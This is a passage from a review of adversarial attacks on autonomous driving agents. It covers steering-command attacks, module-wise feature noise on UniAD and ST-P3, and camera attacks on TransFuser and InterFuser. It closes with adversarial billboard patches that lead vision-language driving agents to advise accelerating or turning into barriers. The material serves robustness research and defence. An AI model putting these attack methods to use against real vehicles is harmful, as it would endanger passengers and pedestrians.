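This agent is modular, but its weakest part turns an image into a steering angle, much as an end-to-end steering network does. The lane detector that runs before this part makes the agent easier to inspect but cannot correct a wrong steering angle.

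### Attacking the steering command

In *Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks*, Yuting Wu, Lou and colleagues (2023) attacked a modular and an end-to-end agent in the same way, by altering the steering command rather than the sensor readings. To do this to a real vehicle, an attacker would have to send false messages over its internal data network or disturb the steering signal with electromagnetic interference.

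Both agents drove on a motorway in CARLA at 16 metres per second and had to overtake six cars travelling at 6 metres per second. The modular agent was CARLA's Autopilot, which plans a path from map data and follows it with PID controllers. The end-to-end agent learned to drive by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewarded it for following the path, keeping up its speed and avoiding collisions. Neither agent collided with anything without an attack.

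The attacker was another network trained by reinforcement learning. It had no information about how the agents worked and no access to their sensors, but it had its own camera on the car's roof. Training rewarded it most for causing a side collision and penalized it for interfering when the cars were not in a suitable position. Another version, which used only a motion sensor hidden in the car, was somewhat less effective but would be harder to notice.

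A follow-up by the same group, Yuting Wu, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks*, gives the formula for the altered command. Every tenth of a second, the agent proposes a steering adjustment ν between −1 and 1, and the attacker adds a perturbation δ:

steerₜ = 0.1 · (νₜ + δₜ) + 0.9 · steerₜ₋₁

Suppose the car is driving straight and δ jumps to 1. If the agent does not react, the steering command (where 1 is fully right) reaches 0.41 after half a second and 0.65 after a second. If the agent responds with −0.6, the command cannot exceed 0.4. An agent can therefore resist the attack by correcting the steering quickly and accurately. If δ exceeds 1, even the strongest correction cannot cancel it completely.

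In the 2023 study, Yuting Wu and colleagues varied the limit on the attacker's perturbations from 0 to 1.2 in increments of 0.1 and ran ten simulations at each setting. Successful attacks began to dominate at an average perturbation of about 0.6 per step for the modular agent and 0.5 for the end-to-end agent. A successful attack took an average of 1.14 seconds against the modular agent and 0.87 seconds against the end-to-end agent. The modular agent also stayed closer to its path under weak attacks.

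The difference between 0.5 and 0.6 is modest, and both thresholds are approximate. The success measure is also narrow because it counted only side collisions. If the car hit the roadside barrier instead, the attack counted as a failure, even though that crash would also have endangered the passengers.

Yuting Wu and colleagues attribute the modular agent's advantage to its PID controller. This agent, Autopilot, plans its path from the map, which the attack does not change, so the controller keeps steering the car back towards the correct path. The end-to-end agent had to balance accurate steering against the other goals in its reward, and they suggest that it may have favoured speed. NEAT also has a PID controller, but its car left its lane in the injection test because the controller was following a false direction.

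The ranking was less clear in the 2025 study, which used deviation from the planned path as its main measure. The modular agent again coped well with weak attacks but was highly vulnerable to strong ones. The end-to-end agent steered less precisely under weak attacks, and even without an attack, but it resisted strong attacks better. A third agent, also trained by reinforcement learning, received eight numbers instead of images, including its speed, the direction of the next waypoint and the PID terms for its heading error. It remained stable under weak attacks but deteriorated sharply once the perturbation passed a threshold. Which design appears safest therefore depends on the strength of the attacks tested.

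Neither study shows how the two designs would respond to an adversarial patch, because neither agent had to recognise anything in an ordinary camera image. Autopilot plans from map data, and the end-to-end agent received images in which the simulator had already labelled the road and the vehicles.

An agent can also withstand one kind of attack but be vulnerable to another. He and Mori (2024) tested a simple driving agent based on Q-learning, a method that estimates how valuable each action is in each situation. The agent was robust when they manipulated its sensor inputs but vulnerable when they altered its actions directly.

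### End-to-end planners with modules inside

Some newer agents combine the two designs. UniAD has separate modules that track other road users, map the lanes, forecast how others will move, predict which areas will be occupied and plan the vehicle's path. It is an end-to-end agent because all the modules are trained together with planning as the final goal. Its modules exchange learned features, which are large arrays of numbers, instead of the labels and boxes used in a conventional modular agent. It would be hard to write ordinary code that checks whether such an array is plausible.

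Lu Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, developed an attack for this kind of agent that adds noise to the camera images and to the features that pass between modules. In such an attack, as *RobustE2E* (2024) describes it, the attacker adds up the losses of all the modules and repeatedly adjusts the noise at every point to increase the total, much as PGD does with an image.

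*RobustE2E* compared the module-wise attack with five that alter only the images, using recorded scenes from the nuScenes dataset. The targets were UniAD and ST-P3. ST-P3 is an older, simpler camera-based planner with one task each for perception, prediction and planning. The module-wise attack did the most damage to both overall, which is unsurprising because it could alter the data at more points. It also requires much more access, because the attacker has to change numbers inside the running agent, which no patch or projector can do directly.

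The attacks affected some of UniAD's modules much more than others. Its tracking score fell from 0.576 to an average of 0.148, while the main measure of lane mapping fell by only about 5 per cent. Accurate lane mapping did not make up for the tracking errors, and the planned path was on average 1.72 metres from the recorded one, compared with 1.08 metres without an attack.

To find out which connection mattered most for planning, *RobustE2E* added noise at one point at a time. Noise between the tracking and motion-forecasting modules harmed the planned path more than noise in the camera images or noise between mapping and motion forecasting. Noise on the perception side generally affected planning more than noise added after the prediction modules. But in one illustrated scene, noise between motion forecasting and planning shifted the path most, so the order can vary by scene.

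Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, likewise found that the connection between tracking and motion forecasting was the most fragile. The three papers have authors in common, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

The comparison between modules is also problematic because *RobustE2E* set the same numerical limit, 0.2, on changes to the images and to the features at every connection, as there was no established limit for features. A change of 0.2 is large if a feature normally varies between −0.1 and 0.1, but negligible if it varies between −10 and 10. The connection that appears most fragile may be the one where 0.2 is a relatively large change.

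Larger errors in a module also do not always make the car plan worse. Noise aimed at a neighbouring task raised the error in the motion forecasts by 2.32 metres on average, compared with only 0.19 metres for noise aimed at the planned path. Yet the noise aimed at planning damaged the path more. An attacker may need only a small error in the forecast for one particular car, such as the one in the next lane, while large errors about parked cars across the street do not affect the plan.

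UniAD's planning withstood the attacks better than ST-P3's. Its planning error rose by about 59 per cent on average, compared with 83 per cent for ST-P3, and its collision rate rose by 0.74 percentage points, compared with 1.66. *RobustE2E* attributes this to UniAD's larger set of tasks, which can supply complementary information and compensate for each other's errors. That explanation is plausible, but the two agents also differ in other ways. A stronger test would remove individual tasks from UniAD, retrain it and repeat the attack.

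### UniAD, VAD and ST-P3 in a closed loop

Two of these studies also tested agents driving in CARLA. Zhang and colleagues compared UniAD with VAD, another jointly trained planner, which represents lanes and other vehicles' paths as vectors. *RobustE2E* tested only ST-P3.

| Agent | Study | Driving score without attack | Driving score under attack | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Zhang and colleagues | 39.42 | 37.91 | 4% |
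| VAD | Zhang and colleagues | 37.72 | 25.64 | 32% |
| ST-P3 | *RobustE2E* | 88.18 | 29.55 | 66% |

VAD withstood attacks better than UniAD in Zhang and colleagues' open-loop tests, which used recorded scenes, but its performance fell far more than UniAD's in closed-loop driving in CARLA. A team that chose between them using the open-loop results would have picked the agent that did worse under attack in CARLA. The closed-loop result is ambiguous, though, because a 12-point loss in driving score could mean more collisions, more stopped cars or both.

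The result for ST-P3 is not directly comparable with the other two because the studies used different test conditions. *RobustE2E* tested ST-P3 on a long and a short route in Town 1 in three kinds of weather and averaged the results of six experiments. Without an attack, ST-P3 completed the routes almost perfectly. Under attack, it left its lane, collided and failed to complete the route. In one run it veered left into an oncoming vehicle.

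The noise in this test was a fixed pattern that *RobustE2E* had optimised on real scenes from nuScenes and then added to the simulated camera images. It still worked in CARLA, which suggests that an attacker would not need to compute a new pattern for every frame. But the noise may have been strong. If the limit of 0.2 is a fraction of the full brightness range, each pixel value could change by up to 51 out of 255, more than six times the ε of 8 that Sahu and colleagues used. ST-P3 was also very sensitive to natural noise, which raised its planning error on recorded scenes by 2.48 metres, compared with 1.09 metres for the other three kinds of image corruption combined. Some of the damage in CARLA may therefore have come from the amount of noise rather than its optimised pattern. A drive with random noise of the same strength would have separated the two effects.

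*RobustE2E* also attacked JetBot, a small robot car that ran a simple end-to-end network. A single FGSM step with a limit of 0.01 made the car veer off course on a track of about 6 square metres. *RobustE2E* concludes from its closed-loop tests that the complete driving system amplifies the network's weaknesses. Wong and colleagues found the opposite for steering attacks on TCP and NEAT. JetBot's network predicts coordinates that the software converts into commands. The car had no navigation function, so there was no route to compare them with.

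UniAD and VAD can also fail when their camera images are accurate. *Driving in Corner Case* (Geng, Du et al., 2025) tested both agents against an adversarial vehicle. Each agent first drove through a recorded traffic situation while the other vehicles followed their original paths. The test platform then scored 32 possible paths for one of these vehicles by how likely and smooth they were, and how soon the vehicle would hit the agent if the agent repeated its first path. The agent drove through the same situation again, with that vehicle following the highest-scoring path.

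The scores and completion rates of UniAD and VAD fell sharply. The platform chose the other vehicle's path to suit each agent, so the two did not necessarily face the same traffic. The results show that a well-chosen manoeuvre can expose weaknesses in both agents, but not how either would respond to altered images.

### Training agents to resist attacks

Adversarial training exposes a network to attacks while it learns. In the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, training looks for the weights θ that give

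min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part finds the perturbation δ that does the most damage to the current network, usually with PGD. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. The two steps alternate throughout training, which makes it considerably slower than ordinary training.

In a modular agent, developers can apply this method to just the parts that need it. Dinashi retrained the steering network but not the lane detector. The agent, which had been vulnerable before, became much less sensitive to gradient-based attacks and consistently safer in closed-loop driving. This practical advantage of modularity depends on finding the weakest part first, and an attacker could still attack the lane detector with a larger perturbation.

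Yuting Wu and colleagues tried two ways of training their end-to-end agent to withstand the altered steering commands. They first continued its training with attacks of random strength. The agent drove better under attack but worse without one, because it had adapted too closely to the attacks. Mixing in more drives without attacks reduced the problem but did not solve it.

The other defence was a progressive neural network, which keeps the original network for normal driving and adds a second one beside it to handle attacks. This agent outperformed the retrained one under attack and kept its ability to drive normally. However, its developers still had to know the attacker's strategy in advance, so the defence may not work against an attacker who behaves differently.

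Yuting Wu and colleagues used the results of their 2025 study to design a hybrid agent. It keeps the modular agent's PID controller, which copes well with weak attacks, and adds a learned correction for stronger ones. A detector compares the car's movements with those predicted by a model of its motion, and switches the correction on when they differ too much. This reduced the deviation from the planned path by up to 78 per cent. Wu and colleagues note that weak attacks can escape most detectors of this kind, but the PID controller can handle those by itself.

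Developers of planners like UniAD and VAD have to decide how much to protect each module during joint training. Zhang and colleagues add noise to the inputs of the different modules and adjust the weight of each module's loss during training. This method made both planners more robust, but they lost some accuracy on unaltered images.

The benefit for VAD in closed-loop driving is uncertain because the paper gives two driving scores for the protected agent under attack, 35.39 in its table and 26.87 in its text. The unprotected agent scored 25.64 under attack, so training recovered about four-fifths of the score lost to the attack if the table is right, but only about a tenth if the text is right.

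### Why the label is a poor guide

The evidence does not show whether end-to-end agents are generally easier to attack than modular ones. The only experiments that compared the two directly altered the steering command, and which type was more vulnerable changed with the strength of the attack. The other experiments either compared parts of one modular agent or compared different end-to-end agents.

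The point of attack is a better guide to an agent's vulnerability than whether the agent is end-to-end or modular, especially when considered together with the information the agent has left to correct the error. When an attacker changes Autopilot's steering, its controller still has a correct path from the map. When a patch distorts the waypoints of NEAT or TCP, the agent still has the GPS target. Dinashi's agent is modular, but it has no such information to correct a false steering angle from its steering network. A developer could add an independent source of information to either design, but an attacker who could also manipulate that source would remove the protection.

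This leaves some results unexplained. UniAD and VAD both plan from camera images and have internal modules, but one lost 4 per cent of its driving score under attack and the other lost 32 per cent.

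## Do extra sensors and a safety controller protect an agent?

TCP and NEAT kept their lanes because the GPS target gave them a correct direction that the attacker could not change. LiDAR might protect an agent in a similar way, since a manipulated camera image does not alter the laser measurements. A safety controller might also help by slowing the car when its planned path leads into an obstacle.

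Sahu and colleagues attacked only the cameras of TransFuser and InterFuser. Both agents also use LiDAR, but only InterFuser has a safety controller that works throughout the drive. InterFuser generally lost less of its driving score, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to the controller. The designs of the two agents and the infractions behind the scores make this explanation less certain.

### How TransFuser combines cameras with LiDAR

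*TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) joins three camera images into one wide view and turns the LiDAR points into an overhead map covering 32 by 32 metres. The map records how many points lie near the ground and how many lie above it. One branch of the network processes the camera view and another processes the map.

The branches exchange information at four stages through attention, a calculation that lets each patch of one image draw on the most relevant patches of both. For every patch, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. With these lists stacked into the tables Q, K and V, the result is

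A = softmax(QKᵀ / √D) V

where D is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ measures how well each query matches each key. The softmax function turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and each patch receives the weighted sum of the values. If a LiDAR patch gives camera patches a total weight of 0.4, the camera supplies 40 per cent of the weighted sum.

This exchange also lets a camera attack affect the LiDAR branch. Chitta and colleagues examined the attention weights at intersections and found that, at the last of the four stages, between 90 and almost 100 per cent of the LiDAR patches had at least one camera patch among the five they weighted most heavily. Blur in the camera image can therefore change the features in the LiDAR branch even when the laser measurements are correct.

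At the end, the network reduces each branch's output to 512 numbers, adds the two lists and predicts the waypoints from the sum. It has no separate step that compares the sensors and discards the one that seems wrong.

### What InterFuser's safety controller checks

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer*, introduced InterFuser, which combines all the sensors in a single attention network. It receives left, front and right images, a crop from the centre of the front image for distant traffic lights, and a LiDAR map. It predicts ten waypoints, the state of the traffic light, and whether there is a stop sign or an intersection. For each one-metre cell in a 20 by 20 grid, it also predicts the probability that the cell contains an object, and the object's size, heading and speed.

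The controller steers towards the first two waypoints without checking them and intervenes only in the speed. It accepts an object if its probability is above 0.9, or if it is above 0.5 and higher than in the surrounding cells. It then projects the objects' movements forward and calculates how far the car can travel along its path without a collision. Subtracting a margin of 2 metres gives the safe distances for the next half-second, s₁, and the next full second, s₂. The controller looks for the highest speed v₁ after half a second that satisfies

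(v₀ + v₁)T ≤ s₁

(v₀ + v₁)T + (v₁ + v₂)T ≤ s₂

Here v₀ is the current speed, v₂ is the speed after one second and T is 0.5 seconds. With the published settings, the speed cannot exceed 6.5 metres per second or change by more than 2 metres per second in each half-second. The formulas give twice the distance that a steadily accelerating or braking car would cover, which makes the controller more cautious.

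Suppose the car is travelling at 5 metres per second and a parked car is 8 metres ahead in its path. Subtracting the margin leaves 6 metres, and the controller lowers the speed to 3 metres per second, then to 1. If a blurred image lowers the probability the network assigns to the parked car from 0.95 to 0.4, the controller no longer accepts the object and lets the car accelerate to 6.5 metres per second.

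The controller therefore relies on the same network that the attacker is trying to fool. LiDAR may keep the probability high because the laser still detects the parked car, but it cannot detect the colour of a traffic light. The controller orders an emergency stop if the network reports a light that is not green, so a manipulated image that makes the network classify a red light as green will not trigger that stop.

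Wrong predictions were a problem even without attacks. Shao and colleagues found that undetected objects caused 45 per cent of InterFuser's failures. Wrong estimates of properties such as speed and heading caused another 15 per cent, and misread traffic lights caused a further 15 per cent.

The controller nevertheless improved ordinary driving. When Shao and colleagues removed it in a test on long routes in Town 5, the driving score fell from 51.6 to 43.9. Red-light violations rose from 0.02 to 0.10 per kilometre and collisions with vehicles from 0.09 to 0.13. However, the agent completed more of its routes without the controller, 96.3 per cent compared with 88.9.

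### Three camera attacks on one route

Sahu and colleagues used one 1,130-metre route through dense traffic in Town 1. The route comes from Longest6, a set of 36 long routes that Chitta and colleagues compiled for testing agents outside the official Leaderboard. The simulator produced 20 frames per second, and the attacks altered every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame (almost two per second).

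The three black-box attacks were simulated blur, simulated colour strips at three levels of severity, and ghost objects. The ghost-object attack, originally designed to flood object detectors with false detections, takes objects from images collected beforehand and adds them as noise within the limit ε.

Without an attack, TransFuser scored 100 and InterFuser 74.24. The table gives the driving scores under attack.

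| Camera attack | TransFuser, every frame | TransFuser, every 4th | TransFuser, every 11th | InterFuser, every frame | InterFuser, every 4th | InterFuser, every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.13 | 18 | 36 | 1.47 | 26.1 | 70 |
| Ghost objects, ε = 4 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 42 |
| Ghost objects, ε = 8 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60 | 50 | 35 | 42 |
| Colour strips, low | 13.0 | 13.0 | 60 | 70 | 100 | 60 |
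| Colour strips, medium | 69.9 | 100 | 21.6 | 100 | 42 | 70 |
| Colour strips, high | 0.26 | 100 | 21.6 | 60 | 12.6 | 100 |

Both agents failed when every camera frame was badly blurred, even though they also had LiDAR. TransFuser collided 11 times, ran three red lights and got stuck after 65 per cent of the route. InterFuser collided twice, ran one red light and got stuck after 9 per cent.

The other near-zero score has a different cause. With the strongest colour strips in every frame, TransFuser advanced only about 3 metres along the route and then stayed blocked. It hit nothing and ran no red light. TransFuser is one of the LiDAR agents that creep forward after a long stop. After 55 seconds, it moves at up to 4 metres per second for 1.5 seconds, unless the LiDAR detects something in a small area directly ahead. Either that check kept it from creeping forward or creeping did not free it.

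Ghost objects with an ε of 8 are much harder for a person to see than blur. When they appeared in every frame, TransFuser still completed the route but collided five times and ran a red light. InterFuser collided once.

### Did the safety controller make the difference?

InterFuser scored higher than TransFuser in 13 of the 18 attack settings, lower in four and the same in one. Its average score under attack was 57, compared with 35 for TransFuser. Sahu and colleagues attribute InterFuser's smaller losses to the safety controller.

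The collision counts somewhat support this explanation. Across the 18 settings, TransFuser collided 51 times and InterFuser 13 times. The controller's main task is to slow down for objects, and the LiDAR still provided correct evidence of where they were.

InterFuser did worse on red lights, however, with 12 violations to TransFuser's four. This is consistent with the controller's design, because only the cameras can detect the colour of a light. The controller may have helped where LiDAR could correct the network's errors, but not where the agent depended on the manipulated images alone.

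InterFuser's collisions were also more serious on average. The penalty P depends on what the car hit, so a run with one collision, no other infraction and a P of 0.5 must have involved a pedestrian. The same calculation for the other runs gives four pedestrian collisions for InterFuser and one for TransFuser. Pedestrians reflect fewer laser points than cars, so InterFuser may have depended more on its cameras to detect them.

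The controller regulates only speed, so it also could not stop InterFuser from steering out of its lane under continuous blur. InterFuser spent 45 per cent of its drive outside the route's lanes, compared with 3 per cent for TransFuser, and its average distance from the lane centre was 5.13 metres, compared with 1.47. InterFuser's score was higher partly because it got stuck after about 100 metres, before it could accumulate more penalties. It collided more often per kilometre than TransFuser, about 19 times compared with 15.

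The runs without an attack make the comparison harder still. Without an attack, InterFuser hit nothing and ran no red lights, but it drove slowly, made unnecessary stops and ran out of time at 74 per cent of the route. By contrast, it completed the route in 16 of the 18 attacked runs, and in three of those it scored 100, 26 points above its score without an attack.

The attacks may have made InterFuser less cautious. If the network missed some objects in the altered images, the controller would have ordered fewer stops. The timeout may instead have been bad luck, in which case a second run without an attack would probably have scored higher. When blur affected every eleventh frame, the score fell only from 74.24 to 70, but InterFuser completed the route and ran a red light, whereas without an attack it drove slowly and committed no infractions.

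The driving score can also penalise a correct stop. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) tested agents in a corridor that two parked cars had made too narrow to pass. An agent that pushed through and touched the cars averaged a driving score of 52.2, while the agents that stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. A protective controller can therefore make an agent safer and still lower its score.

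InterFuser was also the stronger agent before any attack. In June 2022, it scored 76.18 on the Leaderboard and TransFuser scored 61.18. The two differ in their networks, camera crops and numbers of waypoints, any of which could affect how they respond to altered images.

A direct test would repeat the attacks on InterFuser with its safety controller switched off, much as Wong and colleagues switched off the hand-written rules in TCP and NEAT. Sahu and colleagues compared only the two complete agents. Shao and colleagues removed the controller, but only in drives without an attack.

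TransFuser's LiDAR check would be a better example of independent protection if it ran all the time. It uses the laser points directly rather than the network's predictions, so an attack on the cameras alone cannot change it. Chitta and colleagues tested a version that runs all the time, but without attacks. It raised one model's average score on Longest6 from 42.5 to 49.5 but lowered its Leaderboard score from 50.6 to 41.9. On the Leaderboard, the infraction score improved from 0.68 to 0.77, while route completion fell from 73.8 to 58.6 per cent. They had tuned the size of the checked area on the Longest6 routes, and that size did not work as well on the Leaderboard's secret routes.

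### Do attacks need to alter every frame?

As expected, blur did less damage to both agents as the altered frames became rarer. The other two attacks did not follow this pattern. Ghost objects with an ε of 4 reduced TransFuser's score to 23.4 when they appeared in every frame, but to 1.1 when they appeared in every fourth frame. Under these two attacks, InterFuser's score averaged 70 when they altered every frame and 63 when they altered only every eleventh.

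Stronger attacks did not always do more damage. Sahu and colleagues conclude that ghost objects become more effective as ε increases, but only three of the six pairs of runs in the table show this. Two pairs show no difference, and in the sixth, raising ε from 4 to 8 increased TransFuser's score from 1.1 to 21.6. Medium and high colour strips in every fourth frame left TransFuser's score at 100, but the same strips in every eleventh frame reduced it to 21.6.

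Sahu and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on whether an altered frame hides something important at a critical moment. For example, a strip across a red light matters more than a strip across the sky. Chance is an equally plausible explanation. A tiny change in steering or braking alters how surrounding traffic reacts, and a single collision with a vehicle reduces a perfect score to 60. Sahu and colleagues report one result per setting and do not say how much repeated runs vary.

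TransFuser's results vary a lot even without an attack. Chitta and colleagues evaluated the same trained model three times on all 36 Longest6 routes and obtained driving scores between 44 and 59. They recorded an average of 2.45 collisions with vehicles per kilometre, or almost three on a route of 1,130 metres. A few motorway routes with more than 20 collisions raise this average, so the Town 1 route may usually be easier.

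Even so, TransFuser's perfect drive without an attack may not be typical. Twelve of its attacked runs had three collisions or fewer, not counting the one in which it barely moved, and some of these collisions might have happened without an attack. The 11 collisions under continuous blur and the seven under ghost objects in every fourth frame are much harder to attribute to chance.

The claim that two altered frames per second can destabilise an agent is based on these uncertain runs. TransFuser's two collisions under occasional blur are within its ordinary range, and InterFuser ran one red light. TransFuser predicts its waypoints from a single moment's sensor readings, so its network retains nothing from an altered frame. At 4 metres per second, the car moves only 20 centimetres before the next frame arrives. A brief error can still matter if it affects the PID controllers' averages or makes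 the car move at a dangerous moment.

*ARB4WM* (2026) attacks every n-th frame to find out how often an attacker must interfere to destabilise an agent. The agents it studies carry an internal memory from one moment to the next, which might amplify occasional errors. InterFuser's network processes each moment separately, but its controller tracks objects over time, so a false object could still influence the agent's speed after the altered frame has passed.

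Attacking at a fixed interval also wastes most of the attacker's effort. At 4 metres per second, the Town 1 route would take about 280 seconds, and an attack on every eleventh frame would alter roughly 500 frames, many of them on quiet stretches of road. If crossing an intersection takes five seconds, only about nine of the altered frames would occur during the crossing. An attacker who chose the moment could instead alter all 100 frames of the crossing and no others.

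Studies of driving agents trained by reinforcement learning suggest that timing an attack well makes it more effective. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025) gives crossing an intersection as an example of a rare moment when an attack is most useful. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) describes an earlier method that used only a few attacks but was about as effective as continuous interference. According to *STA* (2026), however, research on attacks that unfold over time has mostly focused on agents with one kind of sensor. Because Sahu and colleagues attacked at fixed intervals, their results are little evidence of how TransFuser or InterFuser would cope with a well-timed attack.

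### When a second sensor helps

In principle, sensor fusion protects an agent as long as an attacker cannot manipulate all its sensors at once. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) challenged this assumption with a single object. They optimised its shape so that neither the camera nor the LiDAR part of the perception system would detect it, then 3D-printed it and recorded it with real sensors. The shape affects both the camera image and the laser reflections, so the attacker does not have to interfere with each device separately.

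*Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) showed that an attacker may not need to affect both sensors. It used patches visible only to the camera against networks that detect objects in three dimensions from camera and LiDAR data. A patch attached to a vehicle could stop some of these networks from detecting it, even though such detectors generally get more of their information from LiDAR. A network that has learned to combine two sensors may respond strongly to a misleading pattern in either one.

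Relying on the stronger sensor can also make an agent vulnerable. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested two fusion detectors with only the LiDAR points in front of the car. Their detection accuracy fell by 89 and 95 per cent, whereas removing the camera images reduced it far less. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on vehicles, lists LiDAR's dominance in the fusion as a condition for a LiDAR attack to reach the planner. It adds that an attack that hides an object causes a collision only if the interference is nearly continuous and the object is close and moving.

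Other results are more favourable to fusion. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) disturbed LiDAR measurements with electromagnetic signals and found that fusion detectors generally withstood this better than LiDAR-only detectors. Training also affects how well a detector copes with losing a sensor. *MambaFusion* (2026) randomly switched off sensors during training, and its detector kept 85 per cent of its detection accuracy without the camera and 67 per cent without LiDAR.

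However, a missing image is easier to handle than a misleading one, because a network can learn that a black image contains no information, while an adversarial image looks much like a normal one. All of these fusion studies also measured object detection rather than driving. Even *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which covers eight camera attacks and three radar attacks, uses recorded scenes and measures errors in detection and depth.

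Newer closed-loop tests address this question more directly, although they use damaged sensor data instead of optimised attacks. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) compared several ways of combining cameras and LiDAR on Longest6. An agent that always weighted both sensors equally did worse than all the others, including those with only one sensor. The damaged data contaminated the good data, so the second sensor made the agent less robust.

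The same study proposes VG-SAF, a method that uses variance estimates to set how much it relies on each sensor. It outscored TransFuser by 10.5 points when the camera data were damaged, 8.5 when the LiDAR data were damaged and 13.7 when both were. An attacker who knew about these estimates might still be able to create a misleading image that the network rates as reliable.

*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) instead let agents adjust to damaged input while driving. Under heavy random noise, this adjustment helped TransFuser++, a successor to TransFuser, which had a collision on four of the ten routes, down from seven. Where the study tried more than one setting, it reported the best result, so the improvement may be smaller on new routes.

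Sahu and colleagues built a detector, also called AD², that looks for inconsistencies between overlapping camera views and between consecutive frames. It correctly classified all 4,450 test samples as normal or as one of the three attacks. However, they had trained it on the same three attacks and did not test it against an attacker who knows about the detector and designs images to evade it.

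## Do agents built on vision-language models fail differently?

Unlike TransFuser and InterFuser, a VLM agent describes the scene and gives its advice in words, so a person can check both. Developers also hope that a language model's general knowledge will help the agent in unusual situations. That knowledge might make the agent harder to fool. For example, general knowledge about bus shelters could let it ignore an odd poster on the side of one.

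Published tests give little support to this hope. Patches on ordinary advertising panels made three VLM agents recommend an unsafe action chosen by the attacker in about three-quarters of camera frames. Language also makes new failures possible. A VLM agent can mention a barrier and still recommend turning towards it, or treat a sign held up by a stranger as an instruction. It is much less certain how often faulty text from the agent leads to bad driving.

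### Three ways to connect an image to a language model

A VLM agent begins with an image encoder, a network that turns each small area of the image into a list of numbers. Its language model works with similar lists that stand for words or parts of words. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) lists the components of Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, which connect the image encoder to the language model in different ways.

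Dolphins encodes images with a version of CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. It then uses cross-attention, the same calculation that TransFuser uses to combine its sensors, except that the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the image. As the model writes its description, it can keep drawing on the areas of the image that best match the text so far. A patch could interfere by attracting attention weight that would otherwise go to the pedestrian.

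OmniDrive encodes images with EVA-02-L. A small network called a projection converts the encoder's output into a form that the language model can process like words, together with the question. The group tested the Omni-L version of OmniDrive.

In LeapVAD, the vision-language model Qwen-VL-7B produces the list of critical objects. A small language model makes the quick decisions, while GPT-4 handles the slower reasoning. LeapVAD also keeps a memory bank of examples for its prompts. If a patch keeps a pedestrian out of the list of critical objects, the later reasoning may have no other information about that person.

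### Patches on a bus shelter and a billboard

Fernandez and colleagues compared the three agents in two scenes in CARLA's Town 4. In one, the car approaches a crosswalk at 30 kilometres per hour while a pedestrian crosses. The patch is on a bus shelter and comes into view at about 30 metres. When the car is 10 metres from the crosswalk, the patch covers only 5 to 7 per cent of the image's width. The attacker wants the agent to write that the road is clear and the driver should accelerate.

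In the other scene, the car travels at 85 kilometres per hour in the right-hand lane of a highway, beside a concrete barrier. A patch on a billboard, which becomes visible from about 80 metres away, is meant to make the agent recommend turning right, towards the barrier.

All figures in the table are percentages of frames. The last two columns compare the frames without and with a patch.

| Agent | Unsafe advice, crosswalk | Unsafe advice, highway | Inappropriate advice without a patch | Mentions the pedestrian | Mentions the barrier |
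|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 73.1 | 79.2 | 3.8 | 92.3 → 21.2 | 88.5 → 47.9 |
| OmniDrive | 71.8 | 75.6 | 5.1 | 89.7 → 34.8 | 91.2 → 58.3 |
| LeapVAD | 68.4 | 81.7 | 6.3 | 94.6 → 48.2 | 87.4 → 52.1 |

The patches had a large effect on all three agents. Over both scenes, the success rates were 76.0 per cent for Dolphins, 75.0 for LeapVAD and 73.5 for OmniDrive. These differences are small, and chance may explain some of them.

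The unsafe advice also persisted, with the longest unbroken run averaging between 6.2 and 7.8 frames. At two frames per second, 6.2 frames last about three seconds, in which a car at 30 kilometres per hour travels 26 metres. That is most of the approach from the point where the patch comes into view. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that requiring three to five consecutive frames to agree before the car acts wouldn't help much.

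None of these figures is a crash rate, and a recommendation to accelerate does not appear to make the car reach the crosswalk any sooner. The comparison scenes also had no patch, rather than a random-noise patch like the one Wong and colleagues used on TCP, so some of the unsafe advice could be a reaction to any garish panel beside the road.

### Mentioning the danger and ignoring it

At the crosswalk, LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2 per cent of the attacked frames and gave the unsafe advice in 68.4 per cent. These add up to 116.6 per cent, so it must have done both in at least 16.6 per cent of frames. On the highway, by the same calculation, Dolphins mentioned the barrier and still recommended turning towards it in at least 27 per cent of frames, and the other two agents each did so in at least 34 per cent.

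A language model can describe a scene correctly and still give driving advice that contradicts its description. A developer who monitors only the description would miss this failure. When a conventional modular agent detects an obstacle correctly, its planner normally has a fixed rule for avoiding it, but nothing guarantees that a language model will advise avoiding an obstacle it has described.

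The size of the effect is uncertain because Fernandez and colleagues counted mentions by searching for keywords, including "person" and "crossing" for the pedestrian. Unless they excluded negative statements, a description such as "no person is crossing" would count as a detection. Some apparent contradictions may therefore be failures to detect the pedestrian.

### Which agent is weakest depends on the distance

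The patches had the lowest overall success rate against OmniDrive, but Fernandez and colleagues call it the most vulnerable agent when they analyse the results by distance. Between 10 and 25 metres, which they consider the critical range for decisions, the patches succeeded against OmniDrive in 82 to 91 per cent of crosswalk frames and 85 to 90 per cent of highway frames. Success against Dolphins peaked at 88.9 per cent at 15 metres. Success rates against LeapVAD were 8 to 16 percentage points lower than against the other agents in this range, but the overall rate on the highway was highest against LeapVAD.

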